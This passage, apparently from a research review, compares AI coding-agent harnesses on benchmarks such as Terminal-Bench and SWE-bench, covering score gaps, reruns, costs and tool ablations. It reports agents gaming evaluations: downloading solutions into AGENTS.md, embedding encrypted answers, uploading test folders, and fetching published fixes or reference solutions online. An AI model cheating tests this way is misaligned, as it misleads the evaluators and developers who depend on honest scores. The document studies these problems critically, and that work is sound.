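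Much of the gap between harnesses may come from one weak harness, the HAL generalist agent. Most of the 64 pairs come from HAL, and many of them include this agent. The data therefore show repeatedly that it does badly, especially on code, but show much less about how far two good harnesses differ. On the full SWE-bench Verified, where many developers have competed, the median gap between a model's lowest and highest entries was only 10 points.

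Donahue's claim that specialised harnesses won in 34 of 36 pairs depends partly on how he labels the harnesses. He counts CORE-Agent as specialised in that comparison but as a generic baseline when Claude Code beats it. He also counts Claude Code as specialised and Open Deep Research as generic, while Gundlach and colleagues do the reverse.

### The top of the range: tuning and broken rules

ForgeCode's 81.8 percent is the top of the Opus 4.6 range on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Without it, the range shrinks from 23.8 to 17.3 points. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the score from ForgeCode's public code and suspect that it depends on unpublished components.

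Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes a more serious problem. ForgeCode starts each task by writing an AGENTS.md file, and in several trials it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The benchmark's team rescored those trials to zero. The update does not give the number of trials or the models involved, so it is unclear how much the rescoring would lower the 81.8 percent score.

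The team removed two other agents. The program file for OpenBlock's OB-1 contained encrypted solutions, and OpenBlock apologised. OB-1 had earlier lost its place, in September 2025, for running with altered time limits. Terminal-Bench (2025) restored it to first place after OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits. QuantFlow's Pilot uploaded each task's test folder during setup, which QuantFlow called an accident. The team now requires a full record of every passing trial and uses an AI judge to check those records for answers found online.

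Most developers break no rules, but they can still fit a harness to the test. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a better harness and to score it. They call this standard practice on Terminal-Bench, because the benchmark is too small and expensive to split. They checked the new harness for text copied from particular tasks, which can reveal memorised answers but not whether the general settings happen to suit these 89 tasks better than others. With Opus 4.6, the open harness Terminus-KIRA scores 11.8 points higher than Terminus 2, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much of that gain would carry over to new work.

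Selection adds to the problem, because developers choose which version of a harness to enter and when. Readers may then see only the best results. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, for example, lists only the best harness for each model on its leaderboard. But chance explains little of the spread. With 95 percent intervals of about ±2 points, typical of the leading entries, the scores of nine equally good harnesses would span about 3 points by chance.

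Epoch AI notes that some harnesses also set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't correct or even see. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 has no cost column, so readers can't compare entries at equal spending. HAL publishes costs, so it is the better source for that comparison.

HAL also has leaks. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine HAL benchmarks and their harnesses, and confirmed in four that task material, such as reference answers or hidden-test information, had entered the prompts, the harness or the evaluator's inputs. Three of the four (SciCode, USACO and the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench Airline) are in the data that Gundlach and colleagues used. HAL's records also list 29 visits by the generalist agent to websites that mirror GAIA. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether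 the leaks or the visits raised scores. The two people coding the evidence agreed on the incident status of only four of the nine benchmarks before discussing their judgments. The leaks make the HAL comparisons less certain, but the evidence doesn't show which harness they favored.

### The bottom of the range: faulty tasks and time limits

The low end of the Opus 4.6 range is doubtful too. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and repaired them in version 2.1, released in May 2026. Some tasks had tests that rejected valid solutions, some relied on a software package or website that had changed since the benchmark's release, and some ran in a container with too little memory. After the maintainers changed the tests for one task, its average pass rate across agents rose from 5 to 80 percent.

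The repairs did not help all harnesses equally. Opus 4.6 rose from 58.0 to 70.1 percent in Claude Code but only from 62.9 to 63.8 in Terminus 2, so the order of the two harnesses reversed. Earlier repairs by the Chinese lab Z.ai suggest one way this can happen. Claude Code crashed because the containers lacked a standard package of system utilities, and on the leaderboard such a crash looks like a weakness of the harness. Repairing only the containers raised Opus 4.5 from 52.4 to 57.9 percent.

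The table uses Snorkel AI's figures to show how many points higher each model scores in its maker's harness (Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI) than in Terminus 2.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | +20.0 | +29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +20.9 | +22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | +8.6 | +10.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +3.9 | +7.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | −4.9 | +6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −4.3 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.7 | −3.6 |

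Two of the seven differences change sign. The large gaps for the two GPT-5.4 models remain after the repairs, but time limits explain most of them. More than half of all failed trials on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time, and this share ranged from 18 percent in Gemini CLI to 68 percent in Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues reran Codex and Terminus 2 with up to 32 times the normal time limit. The gap of about 20 points for GPT-5.4 almost disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from about 30 points to 5.

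Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the harnesses differ more in speed than in capability. That seems right for these models, but a faster harness still benefits a developer who waits for an answer or pays for the extra tokens. Longer limits also let the slower harness spend more, so the scores converge even though the costs differ. Because of the expense, Buchanan and colleagues ran only some agents with the longer limits. Their result is not direct evidence about ForgeCode or Terminus-KIRA, whose developers had to beat the other harnesses within the normal limits.

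### Where the leaderboard stands now

By late November 2026, Snorkel AI had marked Terminal-Bench 2.1 as archived, and versions 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1 had followed. Codex with GPT-6 Astra was in first place on version 2.1 at 87.4 percent. Scores from different versions aren't comparable because the task set now changes between them. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page describes a set of 66 tasks, after eight were removed and 20 revised.

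The best same-model comparisons on Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from runs that the benchmark's team carried out or verified. The official leaderboard, with entries up to June 2026, lists six models in both their maker's harness and Terminus 2, a simple baseline. The maker's harness leads by 5.2 points with GPT-5.5, 4.3 with Claude Opus 4.8, 3.6 with Opus 4.7, 2.7 with Claude Fable 5 and 0.4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Gemini 3 Pro, Terminus 2 beats Google's own harness by 8.1 points. These gaps are much smaller than the 24 points for Opus 4.6 on version 2.0, but the comparisons cover only two harnesses per model and leave out the ones that developers had tuned hardest for the benchmark.

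Several of the gaps between harnesses are also too small to trust. Terminal-Bench and Snorkel AI together report scores of 65.8, 67.1 and 70.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI on version 2.1. The 4.9-point spread within this one harness is larger than the gap between harnesses for four of the six models.

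## Controlled experiments that swap the whole harness

Two leaderboard entries with the same model usually differ in more than the harness. Their developers may have used different reasoning settings, spent different amounts or submitted the best of several versions. In a controlled experiment, one team runs the same model on the same tasks in several harnesses and keeps everything else as similar as it can.

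In most of the 2026 experiments below, changing the harness changed the pass rate by a few points, often too few to distinguish from chance, while costs differed much more. Some experiments found pass-rate gaps of more than 20 points.

### The rerun as a yardstick

A coding agent rarely attempts a task the same way twice, because the model chooses its tokens partly at random and an early difference, such as which file it reads first, can alter the rest of the attempt. Researchers need to know how much results vary between runs of the same setup before they attribute a difference in scores to the harness.

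Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured both. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then reran five of them in all three harnesses under the same conditions. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and included 45 hard tasks, which annotators expected to take a developer more than an hour, and 447 easier ones, which four of the models attempted. The agents had no internet access. The table shows the percentage of the 45 hard tasks that each model solved, averaged over its runs.

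| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23 | 31 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44 | 39 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49 | 49 | 42 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46 | 42 | 40 |
| HY4-Preview | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52 | 46 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81 | 82 | 84 |

Each of the three harnesses scores highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie for first with the remaining one. Their average scores across all the models are within 1.5 points of one another. Rerunning the tests with no other changes shifted the number of hard tasks solved by up to three, or about 7 points.

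Liu and Han then counted flips, meaning tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. The median rerun and the median harness swap each flipped 13 percent of the hard tasks, while the median model swap flipped 26 percent. On the larger set, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a rerun flipped 6 to 8 percent of tasks and a harness swap flipped 7 to 8 percent. The agents also mostly edited the same files. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two reruns scored 0.80, two harnesses 0.79 and two models 0.74.

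The harnesses might still be good at different tasks, with their gains and losses cancelling out. If so, when only one of two harnesses solves a task in the first run, the same harness should tend to be the one that solves it in the second. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one harness of a pair solved the task in each run. The same harness solved it both times in five of these cases, and the successful harness changed in the other seven. When the two models were compared instead, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 such cases. There are too few cases for a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that each harness is better at particular tasks.

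Equal flip rates don't prove that the harness has no effect, because a harness that turned 2 percent of tasks from failures into passes would hardly show among the 13 percent that flip anyway. The size of the gap that the data can exclude is better evidence. On the 447-task set, eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model were precise enough to exclude a gap above 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code, which has 43 built-in tools, and mini-SWE-agent, which has one, differed by only 0.2 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

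### What a small benchmark can detect

The results of two runs of the 45 hard tasks differ on about six tasks. Only those six help show which harness is better, because the others came out the same in both runs. If the harnesses are equally good, each of the six is as likely to favor one as the other. The probability that all six favor the same harness is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent, just under the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. A split of five to one is not significant, since chance produces a result at least that lopsided 22 percent of the time. If only five tasks differ, the result cannot be significant, because all five would favor the same harness by chance about 6 percent of the time.

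Researchers usually want an experiment to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At this rate of disagreement, 45 tasks can't provide that, however large the difference, because many pairs of runs will disagree on fewer than six tasks, which is too few for a significant result. Liu and Han calculate that a true gap of 13 points would reach significance only about half the time.

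With 445 tasks, about 62 would come out differently. A true gap of 5 points would split them roughly 42 to 20, and the test would detect it about four times in five. A common approximation for the number of tasks needed is

*n* ≈ 7.8 × *r* / *d*²

where *r* is the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree and *d* is the true gap, both written as fractions. The Chinese company Zhipu AI advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code for its own harness, ZCode, with the model held fixed. If 14 percent of tasks disagree, detecting a gain of that size reliably would take about 1,900 tasks, almost four times as many as SWE-bench Verified has.

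Even a statistically significant result from one run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and the gap was significant even after correcting for testing several pairs. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Other researchers have seen similar variation without changing the harness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified ten times. According to Liu and Han, the scores for the same model and harness spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness in the model's choice of tokens.

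### Two exceptions with OpenCode

Liu and Han did find a harness effect in two pairings, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode solved 70.1 percent of tasks, compared with 78.2 percent for Claude Code and 79.3 percent for mini-SWE-agent.

The likely cause of OpenCode's lower score is a limit on the length of a single reply. OpenCode cut replies off at 32,000 tokens, often in the middle of the model's reasoning, and did not prompt the model to continue. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed, most without any change to the code. Claude Code's replies hit its limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended there. When tasks on which either harness hit a limit are excluded, OpenCode trails Claude Code by 3.4 points and mini-SWE-agent by 4.6, roughly half the original gaps.

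Attempts to repair the fault gave weaker results. Liu and Han gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to resume a cut-off reply and reran 41 of the tasks it had lost. The pass rate was 63 percent with the prompt and 59 percent without it. Most replies were not cut off again in either version, so much of the recovery came from rerunning the tasks. On a larger group of affected tasks, raising the limit fourfold increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, and the difference was close to significant (*p* = 0.076). The cut-off replies probably explain much of the deficit, but the experiments don't prove it.

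The other exception is OpenCode's 14-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, measured over two runs with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 23. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model. That 14-point lead was the largest gap in 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, so chance probably exaggerates it. Still, OpenCode's standing varied across the seven models by more than sampling error would normally produce.

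Such effects are interactions between model and harness. According to Liu and Han, Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found a significant interaction of this kind in a pre-registered comparison.

### Makers' harnesses against general ones

Anthropic and OpenAI develop Claude Code and Codex alongside their models, so each model might do best in its maker's harness. In February 2026, METR tested this by measuring time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR normally uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. In Triframe, one subagent advises before each action, others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals.

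METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, so it may have done worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR limited Opus to 8 million tokens and GPT-5 to 16 million. Raising the limit to 32 million for Claude Code barely changed the preliminary time horizon, which suggests that the lower limit did not hold it back much. The lack of a user is harder to rule out as a handicap, because both products are designed for a person to check in on the work and METR's tasks have none. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more "if you want". A developer who answers such offers might get more out of Codex than METR did.

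*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compares model makers' own harnesses with deepagents, a general harness that works with models from several companies. Of the 80 tasks, 61 came from three private codebases and 19 from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. Each model attempted every task twice in each harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 percent in Anthropic's harness and 50.0 percent in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 percent in OpenAI's harness and 54.4 percent in deepagents. The uncertainty is large. For Opus, the 95 percent interval runs from 10 points worse in Anthropic's harness to 7.5 points better.

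The average for Opus may also combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse on the private codebases and 23.7 points better on the contest problems, which nearly cancel when weighted by the number of tasks. A test that shuffled the task types gave *p* = 0.003, but Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results and calls for a new experiment to confirm the pattern. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern and solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

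The harnesses differed more clearly in speed. With Opus, deepagents hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts, compared with one for Anthropic's harness. In 11 of those 32, the code was already correct when time ran out. A benchmark that grades only the final code counts these attempts as successes, even though a developer would still be waiting for the agent to finish.

Liu and Han's results for model makers' own harnesses agree with these. Claude Code needs a translation layer to work with other companies' models, which could lower its scores, but it does not need one with Claude Opus 5.5. With that model, it solved 95.1 percent of the 391 easier tasks that all three harnesses completed, about 2 points more than each of the others. The lead was not significant after correction, and Claude Code had no lead on the hard tasks. DeepSeek's own command-line harness solved 21 of the 45 hard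 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the three general harnesses solved between 19 and 23.

Newer releases of a maker's harness don't necessarily score higher, either. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness on a fixed model. Liu and Han report that the study found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, so 35 releases may cover only a few weeks. Liu and Han compared releases further apart, testing a version of Claude Code a year older than their main one. With Claude Opus 5, the older version solved 34 of the hard tasks at less than half the cost of the newer one, which solved 35 or 36. Most of the saving probably came from shorter output, since the older version did not turn on extended reasoning by default.

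### Strong models, weaker models and long chains of work

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired a widely used benchmark of larger coding tasks and then used it to compare harnesses. They ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on all 642 tasks, with one attempt each. The pass rates, in percent, were:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread (points) |
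|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

Dan and colleagues also divided up the variance in whether an attempt passed or failed. The task accounted for 32 percent, the model for 2.7 percent, the harness for 0.3 percent and the particular pairing of model and harness for 0.4 percent. The remaining 65 percent was unexplained.

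These shares understate the importance of both the model and the harness, because the outcome of any single attempt depends heavily on the task and on luck. Averages are easier to interpret. The harnesses' averages across the three models range from 92.2 to 95.2 percent, a spread of 3 points, while the models' averages across the harnesses range from 88.5 to 97.1 percent, a spread of 8.5 points. By this measure, the model mattered about three times as much as the harness, rather than nine times. The ratio would have been higher if the set had included a much weaker model.

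Differences between harnesses also look smaller when scores are high. Inkling scored 84.1 percent in Pi and 91.6 percent in OpenCode, so it failed nearly twice as often in Pi. On 51 especially hard tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every harness, so its small spread across harnesses is not just a result of easy tasks.

The results are less reassuring for longer work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests on one codebase. Each request starts a new conversation but keeps the code from the previous one, and the agent completes the chain only if the final code passes every hidden test. They ran four models on 58 chains in Codex, OpenHands and Pi, and compared each result with the same model's result in mini-SWE-agent.

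No model completed more chains in another harness than in mini-SWE-agent. The gap ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 in OpenHands to 29 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. Completion rates were significantly lower in five of the twelve comparisons: all three with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 in Codex (14 points) and GPT-5.6 in Pi (16 points). GLM-5.3-Flash broke working code in 26 percent of chains in mini-SWE-agent and in 36 to 62 percent in the other harnesses.

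A long chain can magnify a small difference in accuracy. An agent that gets each request right 97 percent of the time will finish 20 in a row without a mistake 54 percent of the time. At 96 percent, this falls to 44 percent. But most of the loss for Opus 5.5 in Codex came from having fewer chains that went wrong and later recovered, about four compared with about ten in mini-SWE-agent. The number of chains completed without a mistake was similar, at 27 in Codex and 29 in mini-SWE-agent.

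The twelve comparisons are also not fully independent. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta compared all three harnesses with the same single run of mini-SWE-agent, so if that run was lucky, all three would look worse. Luck is unlikely to explain a 29-point loss, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

### Why costs differ

Liu and Han compared the cost of different harnesses running the same model on the same tasks. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive harness was smallest with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, where the most expensive cost 3 percent more. It was largest in one of two runs with GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, where the most expensive cost four times as much as the cheapest. The table shows the mean cost per hard task as a multiple of the cheapest harness's cost for the same model, averaged over the runs that Liu and Han priced.

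| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When Liu and Han repeated the runs with GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview, the harnesses came out in the same order by cost, but not by pass rate. But no harness is the cheapest for every model. OpenCode costs the least with the first three models in the table and the most with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

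Most of the cost comes from the fixed text that the harness sends at every step, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps. The system prompt and tool definitions come to about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took 88 steps per task and sent about 75,000 tokens at each, for a total of 6.6 million. Mini-SWE-agent sent 3.7 million (80 steps of 46,000 tokens) and OpenCode sent 1.9 million (55 steps of 35,000). Claude Code also appeared to resend the model's earlier reasoning, and it let the history grow much longer before compacting it.

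With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though it had the least fixed text. The model took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 104 in Claude Code and 88 in OpenCode, and the harness sent the growing history again at each step.

Over two runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task, about three times OpenCode's 1.36 yuan.

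A strict token budget can still create a gap in success rates between harnesses that otherwise perform equally. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses passed about 83 percent of tasks. When Liu and Han counted every attempt with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, Claude Code fell to 53.5 percent, OpenCode to 49.2 and mini-SWE-agent to 33.7. They applied this limit after the runs had finished, and an agent that knew about it beforehand might have used fewer tokens.

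Others have also found differences in token use and cost. Dan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, reports costs of $0.35 to $0.70 per solved task, depending on the combination of model and harness. imec found that the harness affected success less than it had expected, at least among popular harnesses.

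The most striking figure for token use is also the least reliable. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was close to statistically significant. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

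Goose's reported token total seems too low to be a full count. With the first model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, it is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of the 18 turns. An agent that resends its instructions and history at every step could hardly use so few. A counter that recorded only the last call, or left out resent text, would produce a similar total. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands, which they calculated in the same way, differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

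Arjmandi found a similar error in a finished study. Some software includes cached tokens in the input count it reports, and some doesn't. Arjmandi's program always added them, so it counted them twice for deepagents, whose input count already included them. An input of 1,000 tokens, 950 of them cached, was counted as 1,950. In the August 2026 version of the study, deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Anthropic's harness and 1.2 for OpenAI's.

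Even the corrected figure for Anthropic's harness is uncertain. Arjmandi was charged about 41 percent more than the recorded usage accounts for, and 58 runs left no usage record. Depending on which harness the missing spending belonged to, the true cost ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so it isn't clear which was cheaper. Nearly every OpenAI run left a record, and the estimate there came within 2 to 4 percent of the bill.

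### Why some experiments find large gaps

Liu and Han summarise several experiments with whole harnesses that found much wider spreads. In *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the scores of six harnesses running the same pool of models differed by up to 23.8 points. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), the scores of five harnesses with one fixed model differed by up to 27.4 points. In *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), the scores of five harnesses with one model differed by at most 4.9 points, while those of twelve models in one harness differed by up to 16.8.

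Part of the difference in *Agents' Last Exam* comes from the number of entries, since twelve draws from a bell curve typically span a range about 1.4 times as wide as five draws do. After adjusting for this, the model still mattered more than twice as much as the harness.

Of the possible causes of large gaps, **adapter quality** has the most direct evidence. An adapter is the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, for example by passing in the task and collecting the finished patch. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. This 54-point difference is twice the spread between the five harnesses. Careful teams also run into smaller problems of this kind. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Dan and colleagues had to patch some task environments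 before Pi and OpenCode would install. Thirteen attempts still failed after an agent rebuilt part of a project with a version of Node (a program for running JavaScript) that differed from the grader's.

**Single runs** explain less of the spread between harnesses. Suppose five equally good harnesses each run once, and scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lower figure from the reruns on SWE-bench Verified. The five scores would typically span about 3.5 points. Noise of this size could account for much of the 4.9-point spread in *Agents' Last Exam*, where most combinations ran only once, but little of a 27-point spread. Noise could explain a good deal more on a benchmark of only 45 or 50 tasks.

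Model strength can explain only part of why the harness affects some models more than others. Inkling was the weakest of the three models that Dan and colleagues tested, and the choice of harness affected it most. A weaker model may have more trouble with an unfamiliar tool format or a long system prompt. However, GLM-5.3-Flash completed more of Cuadron and Gupta's full set of 280 chains in mini-SWE-agent than GPT-5.6 did, yet it lost far more when it moved to another harness. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in both experiments, barely changed between harnesses on Liu and Han's single tasks but lost 14 points in Codex on the chains.

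Easy tasks leave little room for harnesses to make a difference. When a model already solves 97 percent of a benchmark, a better harness can add at most 3 points. A large context window also narrows the difference, because good context management matters less. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a large gain from shortening old tool results when the window held only about 20,000 tokens. The finding that harnesses barely differ therefore applies best to capable models with large context windows, on tasks like those in SWE-bench.

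Open internet access can exaggerate or hide differences between harnesses. In Liu and Han's early runs, before they closed the network, 312 of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Of the attempts that fetched it, 96 percent passed, against 71 percent of attempts that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model copied reference solutions on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. A harness with better web tools would gain an advantage from such copying, but if every agent can find the answer, real differences between harnesses may not show in the results.

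Closing the network makes the comparison fairer as a test of programming, but it also removes web search and online documentation. Claude Code and OpenCode have built-in web tools that mini-SWE-agent lacks, so Liu and Han's results leave out one way the larger products might help a developer in ordinary work.

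## Experiments on single parts of the harness

Two complete harnesses differ in dozens of ways, so comparing them can't show which part made the difference, and a helpful part may hide the effect of a harmful one. An ablation removes or replaces one part and leaves the rest alone. Researchers rarely ablate the core loop, because it differs little between products. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode, Goose and Gemini CLI all use the same one. The experiments below change the tools, the edit format, the context management or the planning. Each part prevents a particular kind of failure and raises the pass rate only for models that would otherwise fail in that way.

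### SWE-agent's purpose-built tools

In early 2024, language models worked badly in an ordinary Linux shell. To change four lines in the middle of a file, a model had to rewrite the whole file or write a complicated `sed` command, and the shell gave no warning if the edit broke the code. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with commands designed for a model. The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A linter checks every edit for errors without running the code, and if an edit introduces a serious error, the harness discards the edit and reports the error to the model. Searches return at most 50 matches, and if there are more, the harness prompts the model to narrow its query. The harness also collapses all but the last five tool outputs to a single line each.

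On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0 percent of tasks with these tools and 11.0 percent with only a shell. The tasks it solved cost an average of $1.67 with the tools and $1.46 without. The paper's introduction reports a larger gain of 10.7 points because it compares SWE-agent, whose prompt included a worked demonstration, with a shell agent that had none. The gain is 7.0 points when both agents have a demonstration and 9.0 when neither does.

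Yang, Jimenez and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| As designed | 18.0 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Full history kept | 15.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3 |

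A badly designed tool can be worse than none. When search results came one by one, as they do in many editors for people, the model tended to page through every match until it ran out of money or context. Removing the edit command alone lowered the score by 7.7 points, slightly more than removing the whole interface, so adding up the separate losses doesn't show how much each part contributed to the total gain. A difference of 3 points is nine tasks, which could easily be chance in single runs. The loss of 23 tasks without the edit command is less likely to be chance.

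The linter addressed failed edits, which occurred in 51.7 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full SWE-bench. An attempt to edit had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2 percent.

The same team's later mini-SWE-agent has only a shell. According to SWE-agent's *mini swe agent* page, Gemini 3 Pro reached 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified with it. SWE-bench now shows these bash-only results by default for Verified. The 74 percent comes from a newer model and a different set of tasks than the 18 percent, so the two scores don't show how the value of special tools has changed. Measuring that requires testing weak and strong models with and without the same tools.

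### Which models still need special tools

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, wrote a harness from scratch and varied its tools, planning and context management while keeping the loop, the permission rules and the check for stuck agents fixed. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion) on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran each model on each benchmark in 22 settings: five context strategies at four window sizes, one setting without planning, and one with bash in place of the special tools. This made 176 runs, each with one attempt per task.

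The full harness has bash and separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages. The table gives pass rates in percent, with the mean cost per task in brackets, for a context window of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Benchmark | Full harness | Bash only | No planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | SWE-bench | 25.2 ($0.09) | 10.2 ($0.03) | 13.6 ($0.02) |
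| Nemotron 120B | SWE-bench | 44.0 ($0.34) | 42.4 ($0.35) | 46.6 ($0.25) |
| Nemotron 550B | SWE-bench | 65.8 ($2.33) | 69.4 ($1.11) | 67.8 ($3.31) |
| Mistral | SWE-bench | 68.6 ($3.14) | 45.4 ($1.72) | 69.0 ($4.65) |
| Nemotron 30B | Terminal-Bench | 13.5 ($0.14) | 3.4 ($0.02) | 9.0 ($0.08) |
| Nemotron 120B | Terminal-Bench | 28.1 ($0.28) | 23.6 ($0.41) | 28.1 ($0.38) |
| Nemotron 550B | Terminal-Bench | 44.9 ($2.43) | 50.6 ($1.70) | 46.1 ($2.52) |
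| Mistral | Terminal-Bench | 37.1 ($2.22) | 43.8 ($2.75) | 39.3 ($3.71) |

The special tools more than doubled the smallest model's pass rate on SWE-bench. Without them, the model kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66 percent of its bash-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run fell from 71 steps to 15. A harness that tolerated these calls might have saved some of the runs, so the table may overstate how much the tools themselves help a small model.

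The largest Nemotron scored higher with bash alone, by 3.6 points on SWE-bench and 5.6 points on the smaller Terminal-Bench, but only the SWE-bench gain is statistically significant. Using bash alone also cut the cost on SWE-bench by more than half. The model packed several operations into one command, made 32 percent fewer calls, and wrote larger edits that it had to revisit less often.

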